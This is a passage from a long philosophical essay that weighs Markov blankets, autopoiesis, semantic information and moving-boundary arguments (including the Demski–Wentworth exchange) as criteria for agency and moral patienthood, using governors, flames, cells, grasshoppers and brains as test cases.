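By this standard a governor is not an agent. Suppose an engineer reverses the valve, so that the linkage movement that used to close it now opens it. The arms still rise when the engine speeds up, but this now lets in more steam, and the engine keeps accelerating. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent either, because it would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room. They add that the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent, because designers who knew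 about the change would have built it differently. They say the same of most AI systems trained by reward, which adapt only while training continues.

The refitted valve also shows where the active-inference description of the governor stops matching the mechanism. In Baltieri and colleagues' equation, the direction of action depends on ∂ψ/∂a, the effect of action on the arm angle. The refit reverses that effect, so a system that reduced its prediction errors would also reverse its action, but the governor does not. A defender can say that the governor is acting on an outdated model, but then the observer has to revise the beliefs attributed to the governor after seeing what it does.

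I think this is the best of the tests here for distinguishing goal-directed behaviour from behaviour that happens to have a good result, but it has limits. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions. One is that only decisions show the relevant kind of adaptation, which is close to what a sceptic would dispute. The procedure also identifies decisions only among variables that the researcher has chosen and can manipulate. It doesn't determine where the agent's body ends, and it doesn't use a Markov blanket.

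### Information across a chosen boundary

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, also intervene, but they measure how far the effects travel. They use cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and update by a fixed rule. The experimenter designates some cells as the agent and the rest as its environment, randomly either flips a cell or leaves it alone, and checks which other cells later differ. In a system without randomness, each affected cell scores one bit and each unaffected cell scores zero. Averaging these scores gives separate measures of how strongly the agent affects its environment, how strongly the environment affects the agent, and how long a disturbance lasts within the agent while the environment follows its undisturbed course.

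Their theorem is that successful regulation in a specified task requires a minimum amount of information to pass through the controller. This holds when the challenges are unpredictable and call for different responses, and when no other causal route leads to the output. But the same amount of information can accompany success or failure. If the task is to answer each incoming bit with the same bit, a controller that copies its input always succeeds and one that inverts it always fails, though both transmit one bit. Much like the inverting controller, a governor with its valve refitted responds to the engine and affects it as strongly as before, but with disastrous results.

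Even a good regulator can score poorly on the measure of lasting disturbance. If someone nudges a well-damped governor's arms while the engine's speed follows its usual course, the arms soon settle back and the disturbance disappears. LuValle and colleagues warn that erasing a disturbance is not evidence against agency. Their combined score for two-way influence can also mislead. If influence runs only outwards in half the trials and only inwards in the other half, the averages can suggest a strong mutual exchange that did not happen in any single trial.

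The governor therefore has the causal connections that LuValle and colleagues consider necessary for regulation, but this doesn't make it an agent. They leave the choice of boundary to the experimenter and suggest that future work check whether results hold across several plausible boundaries. A Markov blanket might supply candidate boundaries, but their measurements don't require a blanket.

### Whose goal the regulator serves

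Since information alone can't distinguish a good controller from a harmful one, someone must specify what counts as success. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) builds this choice into its definition. An observer first names the acceptable combined states of the system and its environment. The system is a good regulator if some of the acceptable states form a set that the pair never leaves after entering. The observer can then assign each system state the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that system state in the set.

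They prove that these beliefs always update consistently, meaning that an update never rules out a possibility left open by the earlier beliefs and the new evidence. Every good regulator can therefore be read as having beliefs about its environment. For a governor that keeps an engine's speed within limits, each position and velocity of the arms corresponds to a belief that the speed lies in a certain range, and that range generally changes as the arms move. A doorstop is also a good regulator, but it has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a reading trivial and suggest that the interesting cases are systems whose states are closely intertwined with what happens around them.

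The theorem does not require a Markov blanket, and the observer decides which system to treat as the agent, where its boundary lies and what its goal is. Virgo and colleagues mention that the choice of goal could be made less arbitrary by counting as acceptable only the states in which the system still exists. This would help little with a governor, because its iron arms would last at least as long on a shelf as on a working engine.

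## A burning fuse and a living cell: the demand for self-maintenance

A cell, unlike a governor, falls apart soon after it stops working, as its membrane leaks and its proteins break down. This suggests that an agent must at least make and repair the parts and the boundary it needs to keep existing. Friston expected Markov blankets to produce this self-maintenance too, and wrote in 2013 that they lead to "a simple form of autopoiesis", the self-production of living things.

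A flame is a useful test of the idea because it also disappears when it stops working and constantly replaces its matter, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent. Friston cited this turnover in denying that a candle flame has a blanket. But a cell also replaces its molecules, only more slowly, so a theory of blankets that can't account for turnover doesn't fit either well.

### Letting the blanket travel

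In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead argue that tying a blanket to particular matter is too strict, because it rules out flames and travelling waves. They also consider it too lax, because any unburnt stretch of fuse would count as a thing.

Their method starts from measurements of many small elements, such as the fuel, oxygen and temperature at each point along a fuse. Behind these measurements it assumes three groups of hidden variables: s for the environment, b for the blanket and z for the inside of the object. From one time step to the next,

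new (s, b, z) = A × old (s, b, z) + constant + noise

The matrix A has zeros in the entries that would let s and z act directly on each other. Each element is also labelled as environment, blanket or object, and its measurements depend only on the matching group of hidden variables. Labels can change over time, but an element must become part of the blanket before it can move from environment to object or back. As a flame moves along a fuse, the same piece of fuel can start as environment, become blanket, then object, then blanket again, and end as environment.

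A computer adjusts the hidden variables, the labels and the matrix together to find the combination that explains the data most simply. Beck and Ramstead ran each fit at least ten times and kept the one with the best score. To keep the calculation manageable, they let labels change with probabilities that don't depend on the hidden variables. They warn that this makes the fitted model no good for prediction, because its labels soon become guesswork once the data stop.

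The blanket also determines an object's type. If the boundaries of two objects go through the same sequences of states with the same probabilities, the objects affect their environment in the same way. Beck and Ramstead then count them as the same type, even if the machinery inside them is completely different.

That is a sensible rule for predicting how things interact, but it can hide self-maintenance. A cell might make its own membrane, while a device has an identical surface that a technician patches with spare lipids, the fatty molecules that make up membranes. If the two surfaces behave alike, they belong to the same type. They would behave differently only in an environment without the technician, and Beck and Ramstead do say that their types are relative to an environment.

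### The fuse and the simulated cell

For the fuse, Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames, each burning along a row of slightly irregularly spaced fuel particles. They varied the supply of fuel and oxygen, so the flames travelled at different speeds, some moved in pulses, and some went out.

In the best-scoring solution, the object is the zone where fuel is burning. Its blanket has two parts, one at the front of the zone and one at the back, and the environment includes the fresh fuse ahead and the burnt fuse behind. When the flame dies, the object disappears. Some runs instead labelled the burnt stretch as the object and the burning zone as its boundary, but these solutions scored lower. In the plotted example, the object's internal variable follows the release of heat, while the environment's variable reflects the flame's position.

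The cell came from Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract or repel one another depending on distance. A disordered soup of particles gathers into a ring around a small cluster, like a membrane around a nucleus, and the ring later grows rotating arms. Beck and Ramstead wanted to find the cell's parts, so they allowed for up to eleven objects. The method used five: the disordered soup, the early membrane, the membrane with arms, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. Eight particles that wander between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing from one object to another.

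These results don't distinguish a flame from a cell. Both are assigned objects and blankets, but we can't tell from the labels or the blanket's statistics whether an object made its own boundary. If anything, the flame is the better example of self-maintenance here, because its heat ignites the next piece of fuel. The particles in the simulated cell only push and pull, and none makes or replaces another.

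Two other tests show how little this scheme requires of an object. In Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that knock against each other, the most common solution labels whichever balls are swinging as the object, so the object vanishes at one end of the row and reappears at the other. The Lorenz system consists of a single moving point, which is labeled as the object while it circles on one side and as the environment while it circles on the other. These labels may still summarize the motion well. Beck and Ramstead say the labels have no metaphysical significance and are useful for prediction and data compression. Possati, who builds on the method, also separates the algorithm that finds a blanket from Friston's reading of the blanket as a physical boundary, and notes that the derivations don't depend on that reading.

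So a flame can have a Markov blanket. This answers an objection to the theory, but it also removes one of Friston's few examples of things without one.

### A boundary that the system makes

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis* for the organisation of living things. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, restate the definition. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and it meets two conditions:

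1. The components, by interacting, keep regenerating the network that produces them (self-production).
2. They make the system a distinct unit in the space where they exist (self-distinction).

A more general idea is *operational closure*. In an operationally closed network, every process depends on at least one other process in the network and helps to keep at least one other going. In a much simplified cell, enzymes turn nutrients into membrane lipids and more enzymes, and the membrane stops the enzymes from drifting away. The network is *precarious* if its processes would run down without one another. Nutrients, heat and even genes can still come from outside a closed network.

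Self-maintenance requires more than order or persistence. A crystal growing in a solution organises itself and then lasts, but it doesn't rebuild the processes that formed it. A block of spins in a grid does even less to sustain its blanket, since the spins around it are there whether or not anything treats the block as a unit. Finding a blanket requires only the probabilities of the variables, but identifying closure requires knowing which processes produce or sustain which others.

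The two boundaries may not coincide. Di Paolo and colleagues point out that a cell's membrane belongs to the closed network and doesn't lie at its edge in any organisational sense. Bacteria also have an immune system, CRISPR, which helps keep them distinct by cutting up the genes of invading viruses, but it isn't a surface. Gravity and ionising radiation act on the inside of a cell without first acting on its membrane, so the membrane may fail to screen off the inside while the cell remains well organised.

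Closure also has boundary problems. If a plant and a snail are sealed in a jar, the snail uses the oxygen the plant gives off, and the plant uses the snail's carbon dioxide. Their processes sustain one another, so the pair seems to form a closed network. One can answer that the pair fails the second condition of autopoiesis, because neither of them made the glass that keeps the gases in. But this answer relies on the production of a boundary, which means that mutual dependence alone is too weak a criterion.

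### Does a flame qualify?

A candle flame comes closer to maintaining itself than a crystal does. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning releases more heat. In a hydrogen flame, the reactions also regenerate the short-lived atoms and molecular fragments that keep them going. If any of these steps stops, so do the others, which makes the flame precarious. The burning zone, with its front and back, also exists only because of the burning. On a loose reading, a flame is operationally closed and may even produce its own boundary.

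López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, set a stricter standard. In their theory, a living organisation must produce and maintain the constraints that direct its chemistry, such as enzymes and membrane channels. These constraints act, decay and get replaced at different speeds. A candle flame makes no comparable constraints. The wick and the air supply shape its course, and it produces neither. They also think life requires symbols, such as genes, that help build the machinery that interprets them.

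They also take a distinction from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, between systems that only maintain themselves and systems that can switch to another way of maintaining themselves when conditions change. A candle flame shrinks and goes out when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium that runs short of sugar can swim somewhere else. This difference seems more relevant to agency because it matches the modulation that Barandiaran and colleagues required, which a flame would lack even if it made its own wick.

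### Whether a blanket already contains closure

Kirchhoff and colleagues argued in 2018 that a Markov blanket expresses operational closure in statistical form. This idea is attractive because it addresses what Varela called a paradox, that an organism must set itself apart from its surroundings yet remain coupled to them to stay alive. A blanket allows both, since inside and outside remain statistically distinct but still influence each other through sensory and active states.

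It also allows the boundary to extend beyond the skin. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles held by hairs on its abdomen, and the bubbles take up fresh oxygen from the water. Kirchhoff and colleagues include the bubbles in the insect's blanket because it couldn't survive underwater without them.

But they also say that any system with a Markov blanket embodies processes of autopoietic self-generation, and their example contradicts this. Two pendulums hang from a beam, which they treat as the blanket between the pendulums. Neither pendulum makes or repairs the beam. The "adaptive" active inference they require for autonomy doesn't guarantee self-generation either, because a system could choose among actions by their expected consequences without producing any of its own parts.

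More recent work on nested autonomy makes a weaker claim. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe cells with their own blankets inside an organism with a larger one, and argue that each level keeps some independence while the larger scale constrains it. They also say that autopoiesis and self-organisation generate an organism's boundary, which the blanket describes formally. If so, the blanket can be accurate and useful without explaining why the boundary exists.

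Di Paolo and colleagues think that the standard formulation cannot accommodate this production. It assumes a blanket and a steady state. Once the system reaches that state, its organisation endures, and nothing in the mathematics requires a part to break down or another to replace it.

### Steady states and history

Their other objection concerns change over a lifetime. Living things exhibit *adaptivity*, the capacity to regulate themselves and their relation to their surroundings so as to avoid heading towards death. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that an adaptive act changes the rules by which a system moves, and sometimes the variables needed to describe it. For example, a model of the order in which a crawling infant's muscles fire doesn't by itself generate the order needed for walking. A system in a steady state, by contrast, has fixed probabilities, and its past eventually stops affecting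 its behaviour.

This seems too strong for routine acts. A bird may fluff its feathers every cold night, but if we include feather position among its variables, their distribution can stay much the same from month to month. Di Paolo and colleagues allow that such an account might cover switches between routine activities, but they reply that it can't cover learning to drive or giving up an old interest unless everything a person does is statistically routine.

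Metamorphosis is a still harder case, because a caterpillar breaks down into a mass of largely undifferentiated cells inside its chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly. Kirchhoff and colleagues adopt the philosopher Andy Clark's suggestion that the whole life cycle counts as one strategy for minimising free energy. But each insect goes through the cycle only once and then dies, so any steady state here belongs to the population, not to the insect whose boundary was in question.

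Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, defend a compromise. They accept that the free energy principle needs an account of where an organism's values come from, but think the principle can supply the mathematics for autonomy and adaptivity. They cite as evidence a simulated bacterium that learned to steer by a chemical gradient while minimising expected free energy. They suggest that organisms are *metastable*, returning to certain patterns without settling into any of them, which would give history a role. As far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models this would require.

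The moving blanket answers part of the criticism. Beck and Ramstead describe whole histories without assuming a steady state, and their labels let matter pass through an object. But the matrix A and the probabilities of relabelling stay fixed within each fitted model, so the method can follow the replacement of parts more easily than it can follow an organism that develops new ways of behaving. Their general theory allows constraints that vary over time, but somebody has to specify them.

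Kathryn Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) raises a more basic problem. As López-Díaz and Gershenson present her argument, treating blankets as the foundation of autonomy presupposes the organisation that blankets were supposed to identify. Because a blanket is relative to a model, it can't explain why a living boundary exists, how it persists as its parts are replaced, or why maintaining it matters to the organism. Nave finds similar circularity in accounts of active inference that start with an organism's model of the world already in place and only adjust its parameters.

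López-Díaz and Gershenson respond by reversing the order. One first establishes that a system produces its own constraints, and only then looks for blankets among its processes. A candidate blanket has to pass a functional test:

- Does the process respond to disturbances through something that really measures them?
- Does it affect the rest of the system through something that really controls it?
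- Does it help to maintain the processes that maintain it?

The result is a set of overlapping blankets around component processes rather than one blanket around the organism. This builds on an earlier proposal by Kiverstein and colleagues, in which the active states of one process help maintain the sensory states that another needs. The blanket is still modestly useful as a redescription. It is unclear whether anyone can apply the test to a real cell, and López-Díaz and Gershenson call their programme of measurements preliminary.

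Their theory also treats self-maintenance as not enough for agency. Chemists have made polymer capsules that grow and multiply, but López-Díaz and Gershenson don't count these as agents. An agent must also have an internal variable that anticipates the future, and must use it to change how it interacts with its surroundings. To show this, an experimenter would need evidence that the variable predicts what happens later and that disturbing it changes what the system does.

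### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much a system's survival depends on information. They call any correlation between a system and its environment *syntactic information*. *Semantic information* is the part the system needs to keep existing. To measure it, they destroy the correlation, let time pass and check how much worse the system does.

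Here is an example with invented numbers. Food lies to the left or right of a cell with equal probability. A chemical inside the cell indicates the correct side 90% of the time, and the cell swims to whichever side it indicates. The cell survives the day with probability 0.9 if it reaches the food and 0.3 if it doesn't, so its overall chance is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

Now shuffle many such cells among many such places. The same chemicals and the same food are still there, but a cell now swims the right way only half the time:

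0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

For comparison, consider a rock in a field that is equally likely to be sunny or shaded. The rock's core matches the field, warm in sun and cool in shade, also 90% of the time. The rock stays in one piece for the day with probability 0.999 in either condition, so shuffling the rocks among fields doesn't change that probability.

| Invented example | Cell | Rock |
|---|---|---|
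| Information about the surroundings | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Chance of lasting the day | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Chance after scrambling | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| Loss from scrambling | 0.24 | 0 |

The cell and the rock carry the same amount of syntactic information, but only the cell's is semantic. A mutant that always swam away from the side indicated would survive with probability 0.36. Scrambling its information would raise this to 0.60, so the information has negative value.

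Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure survival by entropy, reasoning that a system that still exists occupies relatively few states. Suppose a living cell is equally likely to be in any of 4 states, and a dead cell in any of 1,024 others. Scrambling then raises the entropy from about 3.9 bits to about 6.2, which again counts as a loss.

Their examples include a bird that hides food and remembers where. If the bird is moved to a different forest, it is more likely to die within the year. A hurricane is far from equilibrium and needs a constant flow of heat, but if it moves to another stretch of equally warm sea, it does about as well an hour later. Two flames swapped between similar candles would also do about as well. This measure therefore groups the flame with the rock, although the flame looked more like the cell when judged by self-production.

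These conclusions depend on which places are included in the shuffle. If the hurricane's possible surroundings included winter seas, many hurricanes would die out over cold water, and the match between storms and warm water would look like information the storms need to survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their measures are relative to the starting probabilities, the timescale and the division between system and environment. They suggest choosing all three to maximize the measures, which might detect agents automatically. This would select a boundary by what it does for survival, without requiring a Markov blanket.

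Semantic information isn't the same as self-maintenance, however. A cell in a broth with food everywhere would gain little from information about its surroundings, so it would score close to zero even though it kept rebuilding its membrane. A positive score doesn't require life, either. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* (2023) notes that the measure also applies to non-living synthetic cells, provided they are out of equilibrium.

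### What the demand would exclude

A strict demand for self-production excludes the rock, the crystal, the pendulums and the governor, and, on López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard, the flame. It also excludes ordinary software. A program doesn't make the chips it runs on or replace them when they fail, and its file stays on a disk whether or not anyone runs it. Some programs do a kind of repair by restarting their own crashed parts, but people still maintain the machine. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that current AI systems can be highly skilled even though their own continued existence is not at stake. They don't rule out artificial systems whose existence would be at stake, but such systems would have to produce and repair the structures that guide their own behaviour.

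Because it has proved difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves, some researchers aim for a weaker form of self-maintenance, which Kiverstein and colleagues call sensorimotor autonomy. A robot's patterns of movement and perception would sustain one another, much as practice sustains a habit. The robot could then have norms of its own without a metabolism, although people would still have to repair its body.

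Whether excluding software is a merit depends on what one uses the word "agent" for. A program that revises its plans when its actions start to have different effects can pass Kenton and colleagues' test without repairing anything, and passing may be enough if the aim is to predict what the program will do. Defenders of self-maintenance answer that such a program can fail only by somebody else's standard. Even if its users delete it when it performs badly, it doesn't maintain itself by performing well, because the users are the ones who keep it in existence.

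## A walking animal: blankets around something that moves

Many living things stay alive by moving. A hungry bacterium swims and a cold cat looks for a patch of sun, and where they end up depends on what they meet on the way. Sam Eisenstat, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this alone prevents Markov blankets from serving as the boundaries of agents. His colleague Abram Demski published the argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (November 2023) and later withdrew the general form of it. This left the narrower problem of how to attach a blanket to something when nobody knows in advance where it will be.

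### A fixed set of places

Suppose we describe the world as a network of variables, one for the contents of each small region of space at each moment. A blanket and its inside are then two sets of these variables. Because every moment has its own variables, the sets can follow a moving thing if its path is predictable. For a train that always runs on time, we could list the stretch of track it occupies at noon, the stretch it occupies a minute later, and so on.

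No such list exists for an animal that turns towards food or away from a noise. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, which summarises an earlier conversation, gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions depending on what it senses. The network has to represent both hops. If the inside of the blanket includes both landing places, it includes some empty air. If it includes only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the hop.

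A blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone sees which way the grasshopper hops. The same set therefore has to work for both hops, and waiting to see which one happens doesn't help.

One reader of the grasshopper example objected that the best predictive model of a grasshopper has a variable for the grasshopper itself, rather than for regions of space. Position is one of the grasshopper's properties in this model, so a hop changes the position but not the boundary. Demski agrees that a blanket is easy to draw in such a model, but whoever built the model had already found the agent and so doesn't need a blanket to find it.

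Biehl had made a similar argument in his 2017 thesis. His main example was the glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A set of variables can include different cells at different times, so it can follow a glider through one run. In another run the glider may start somewhere else or head in another direction, but the set stays the same. Biehl thinks living things vary in this way too. If two identical aquariums hold one fish each, physics allows either fish to be in the same position in its tank as the other.

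### One bit and two places

In a small example, an animal carries one bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A signal sends the animal left or right, also with equal probability. The place it goes to then holds the animal's bit, and the other place holds air, whose bit is random.

| Candidate for "the animal" | Always includes the animal? | Ever includes air? | Information about the animal's bit |
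|---|---|---|---|
| The left place | no | yes | 0.19 bits |
| Both places | yes | yes | 0.50 bits |
| The bit wherever the animal is | yes | no | 1 bit |

The left place matches the animal's bit 75% of the time, always when the animal is there and half the time when it isn't. The same is true of the right place. Someone who sees both places learns the animal's bit when the two agree, but learns nothing about it when they differ. The last candidate is a rule rather than a place or a set of places. It uses three variables, reading the left bit if the signal was "left" and the right bit otherwise.

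To test for screening, we can give each place three bits, for a core, a skin and the ground. Where the animal is, the skin bit copies the core bit correctly with probability 0.9, and the ground bit copies the skin bit correctly with the same probability. Elsewhere, all three bits are random and independent.

For someone who doesn't know the signal, the core and the ground on the left share about 0.075 bits of information, and still share about 0.025 bits given the left skin. So the left skin doesn't screen off even the left core, because if the core matches the skin, the animal is probably there, and the ground probably matches too. The skin *wherever the animal is*, however, screens the animal's core exactly from the ground beneath it, the air in the other place and the signal.

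### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Demski's post that the blanket equation doesn't require a blanket to be a set of nodes. Any random variable that screens off one group of variables from another will do, including the state of the animal's skin, wherever the animal is. Eisenstat's argument applies to what Wentworth called structural blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut a network in two.

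Demski accepted this and marked the post as no longer endorsed. He explained that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. The argument still works against anyone who builds an agent's blanket out of fixed regions of space and time.

Wentworth had expected more objections, so he raised one himself. We can't tell which variables, or which function of them, form an agent's blanket unless we know where the agent will be, and if we know that, we have presumably already conditioned on its location. He concluded that agents' boundaries are still basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest version of the idea lacks some account of where the agent is. Demski disagreed even with this qualification, arguing that someone can know that the temperature of a person's skin, the light falling on it and so on together form a blanket without knowing where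 the skin is.

The example supports Demski on one point and Wentworth on another. The animal's skin screens exactly even for someone who has no idea which way the animal went, as Demski would expect. But the definition of "the animal's skin" uses the signal to choose a place, and without that rule there are only a left skin and a right skin. So Wentworth is right that something is missing, but it is a rule for locating the animal, not knowledge of where it is.

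Screening can't supply this rule. If we reverse the rule and read the core, skin and ground wherever the animal is *not*, we get three bits of air that are independent of everything else. The air's "skin" then screens the air's "core" exactly as well as the animal's skin screens the animal's core. So a blanket doesn't pick one boundary among many, and allowing blankets to move only adds candidates.

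The exchange changes little for the other three questions about blankets. It removes one reason to think that agents can't have blankets, which matters to anyone who believes a blanket is necessary for agency. It doesn't show that a blanket is sufficient, since a tumbleweed's path also depends on what it runs into, and so it needs a moving blanket as much as a grasshopper does.

### Finding the animal

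Wentworth had worked on the locating problem before, in *Pointing to a Flower* (2020). He imagined a simulation of every molecule in a garden and asked how a program could keep track of one flower that a user had outlined at the start. The program can't follow the original molecules, because the flower replaces them. It can't watch the original place, because the flower may move. It can't search for a lookalike, because the flower will wilt and may look more like its neighbours than like its former self.

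His proposal compares outlines by how much one has to know about their contents to predict things far away. The best outline requires less information than any slight variation on it. The layout of a flower's veins and cells, for example, stays much the same from one day to the next. As long as the outline follows the flower, most of this detail is useless for predicting anything distant, because the jostling air or water molecules around the flower wipe out its effects. But if the flower drifts out of its outline, it becomes one of the distant things, and every detail of its earlier cells helps to predict its later ones.

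In the version of the example with one bit per place, an outline that moves with the animal requires no information about its bit, while an outline that moves the other way requires the whole bit, because the bit is now outside. For a real flower, the difference would be enormous.

This is a promising way to track something, but the user has to supply the first outline. If the user outlined a petal, it would pass as easily as the whole flower. Wentworth thinks that the north half of a flower or a cubic metre of air would fail, since neither has a natural continuation over time. He also had to penalise complicated outlines, to exclude ones such as an outline that follows every particle the flower touches.

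Eisenstat's difficulty also arises here, because an outline in *Pointing to a Flower* is a set of the model's variables. If the flower's path depends on chance, no single outline fits every path. One must either compare outlines when the path is known but the flower's details are still uncertain, or let the outline depend on the path. Beck and Ramstead's method does the second. Its labels move with an object, and it infers the boundary's location from the data as another hidden variable.

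Biehl's solution was to treat things as patterns instead of sets of variables. A pattern fixes particular values at particular places and times within one history, so the animal is a different pattern in a history where it goes left than in one where it goes right. This still requires a criterion for which patterns count as things. *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) proposes counting a pattern if its parts make one another more probable, however the pattern is divided. The idea is that half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also pass this test, and Biehl doesn't claim that everything that passes is an agent.

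The test doesn't distinguish the one-bit animal from a pattern that is partly air. If the animal starts in the centre, the pattern "1 in the centre, then 1 on the left" has probability 3/8, compared with 1/4 if its two parts were unrelated, so it passes. But "1 in the centre, then 1 on the right" passes with the same numbers. If the animal carries a 1 to the left and the air on the right is also 1, both patterns occur in the same history and both count as things. A real animal has far more than one bit, and air would almost never match all of them. The greater obstacle for real animals is computation, because the test requires checking every way of dividing every pattern. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani carried it out only for very small systems and lacked the computing power to try it on colliding gliders.

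Patterns also make it harder to say what an action is, since a pattern already contains everything the thing does. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) say that a thing acts if another thing could have occupied the same place in exactly the same surroundings and been different a moment later. The difference can be in their positions, so the definition covers movement.

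By this standard the animal's turn to the left is not an action, because any animal that received the same signal would have gone left. It would be an action if the animal's hidden bit had decided the turn. That seems a sensible way to divide responsibility between the animal and the signal, but the standard also counts carrying a 1 as an action if another animal in its place might have carried a 0. Biehl and Polani don't require actions to have a purpose, and they leave defining goal-directedness to later work.

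None of these methods fully handles birth, death and division. "The bit wherever the animal is" has no value once the animal is dead, and if a cell divides, there are two candidates. LocalCharts, a site for shared research notes, lists as an open problem how to describe systems that appear, disappear or replicate within a larger system.

### Whether causal direction survives

Friston's sensory and active states depend on the direction of influence, and so does Critch's proposal to use boundaries in AI safety. But a variable constructed from many others has no arrows of its own in a causal network to show that direction. Demski, whose post was aimed mainly at Critch's proposal, raised this difficulty after accepting Wentworth's reply. Eisenstat was only partly satisfied with the reply for a similar reason. If blankets no longer have to be built from a causal model, they may lose useful properties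 that they would otherwise have automatically.

We could change "the bit wherever the animal is" from 0 to 1 by flipping the bit inside the animal. But because the rule consults the signal, we could also wait until the animal has moved and then change the signal. The rule would then read the air in the other place, and if that air holds a 1, the variable changes even though nothing has happened to the animal. Before we can ask what the variable causes, we have to decide which ways of changing it count.

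Another commenter in the discussion pointed to *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch 2022), which defines an organism's inside, its boundary and its environment as functions of the complete state of the world. The three needn't be separate regions of space, but together they must account for everything without counting anything twice. The commenter argued that any way of picking out an agent must depend partly on the state, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere and so can't do so by themselves.

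Demski wondered how to define conditional independence for a boundary whose variables depend on the state of the world, and guessed that the suggestion was equivalent to Wentworth's. The two are equivalent in the example. The rule for choosing a place stays fixed and only its result changes, so the bit it returns is an ordinary random variable and the blanket equation applies as usual. This makes the moving boundary well defined, but doesn't determine which ways of changing the variable are allowed.

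Another commenter proposed *causal abstraction*, which does address that. It uses a high-level model with variables such as the animal's position and its bit, and a translation from every detailed state of the world to a state of the model. Intervening on the detailed world and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention in the model.

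Flipping the bit inside the animal passes this test, because it corresponds to changing the animal's bit in the model. Changing the signal before the move also passes, since the animal goes the other way and keeps its bit. Changing the signal after the move fails, because the animal then jumps to the other place in the translation when it hasn't actually moved. So the test rules out using the signal to locate the animal, although screening did not. A better rule would select something that travels with the animal.

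Wentworth had turned to causation in *Pointing to a Flower* for a different reason. Someone who knew the position of every molecule would have no uncertainty left, so there would be no shared information to compare outlines by, but they should still be able to recognise a flower. He suggested that an outline's summary should also cover what would happen far away if someone interfered with the flower or its surroundings.

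Nobody in the discussion worked out such a translation for a moving agent. Even a translation that respects interventions wouldn't be enough to pick out the animal, because a model of the air wherever the animal isn't could respect them too. But a high-level model with causal arrows would at least provide the variables that Kenton and colleagues need to test whether the animal would adapt if its turns had different effects.

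## A brain, its hemispheres and a nation: blankets and moral patients

A person has neurons, two brain hemispheres, a whole brain and a body, and may belong to a nation of some 300 million people. Friston finds Markov blankets at all such scales. Even a rule that could track a person through a crowd wouldn't settle which of these nested things are moral patients.

The question is most pressing for *moral patients*, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. If a Markov blanket were enough to make something a moral patient, each person would contain about a hundred billion of them, one for each neuron in the brain, and would also be part of several larger ones. Even if each neuron counted for only a billionth of a person, the neurons in one brain would together count a hundred times as much as the person. Groups of neurons add many more candidates. Ten brain regions can form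 1,023 groups, and if each group had a blanket, as groups of sites in the grid did, one headache would count once for every group it involved.

### Where a mind ends

Counting would be easier if only one of a mind's blankets mattered. In *The self-evidencing brain*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues for such a boundary. He assumes that everything the brain does is a way of reducing errors in its predictions of sensory input. A hypothesis that explains some evidence also gains support from it. For example, a footprint in the snow is evidence of a burglar because a burglar would explain it. But if someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, you can't answer by citing the burglar, and you need independent evidence. A brain can't get independent evidence about its sensory input as a whole, because it would need a source of information other than its senses.

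Hohwy calls the resulting limit an *evidentiary boundary*. On his account, the mind begins at the receptors that sense the world and the body, and it ends where the brain's predictions about movement exit, mainly in the spinal cord. A person's own hands and heart are therefore outside the mind, among the hidden causes that the brain has to infer. Hohwy's later book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, describes the mind as "blanketed behind our sensory organs".

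Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, accepts that organisms have blankets but denies that these pick out a single, fixed boundary. A spider's web helps keep the spider alive, so we can draw one boundary around the spider and another around the spider and its web. We can do the same for a person and the notebook they rely on to remember addresses. Hohwy had objected that two overlapping boundaries would be evidence for two distinct but overlapping agents. Clark considers overlap normal because a body consists of many layers of blankets, and which layer we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

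Clark's pluralism causes few problems if the aim is to explain behaviour. It doesn't work for identifying moral patients, because whether a being can suffer shouldn't depend on what somebody else wants to explain. But Hohwy's boundary doesn't pick out just one patient either. He says that even a rudimentary system, whose model carries barely any information about its surroundings, is secluded in exactly the same sense as a brain. Each hemisphere receives signals from the other and presumably predicts them, so each would have its own evidentiary boundary.

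Clark also doubts that blankets can settle what belongs to a mind. In one experiment, Botox injections that stiffened people's faces made them slower to read sentences about emotions. Someone might ask whether the facial movements are part of the thinking or only an input to it, but Clark points out that asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket just restates that question. Menary and Gillett (2022) conclude in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind* that neither Pearl blankets nor Friston blankets can settle where a mind ends.

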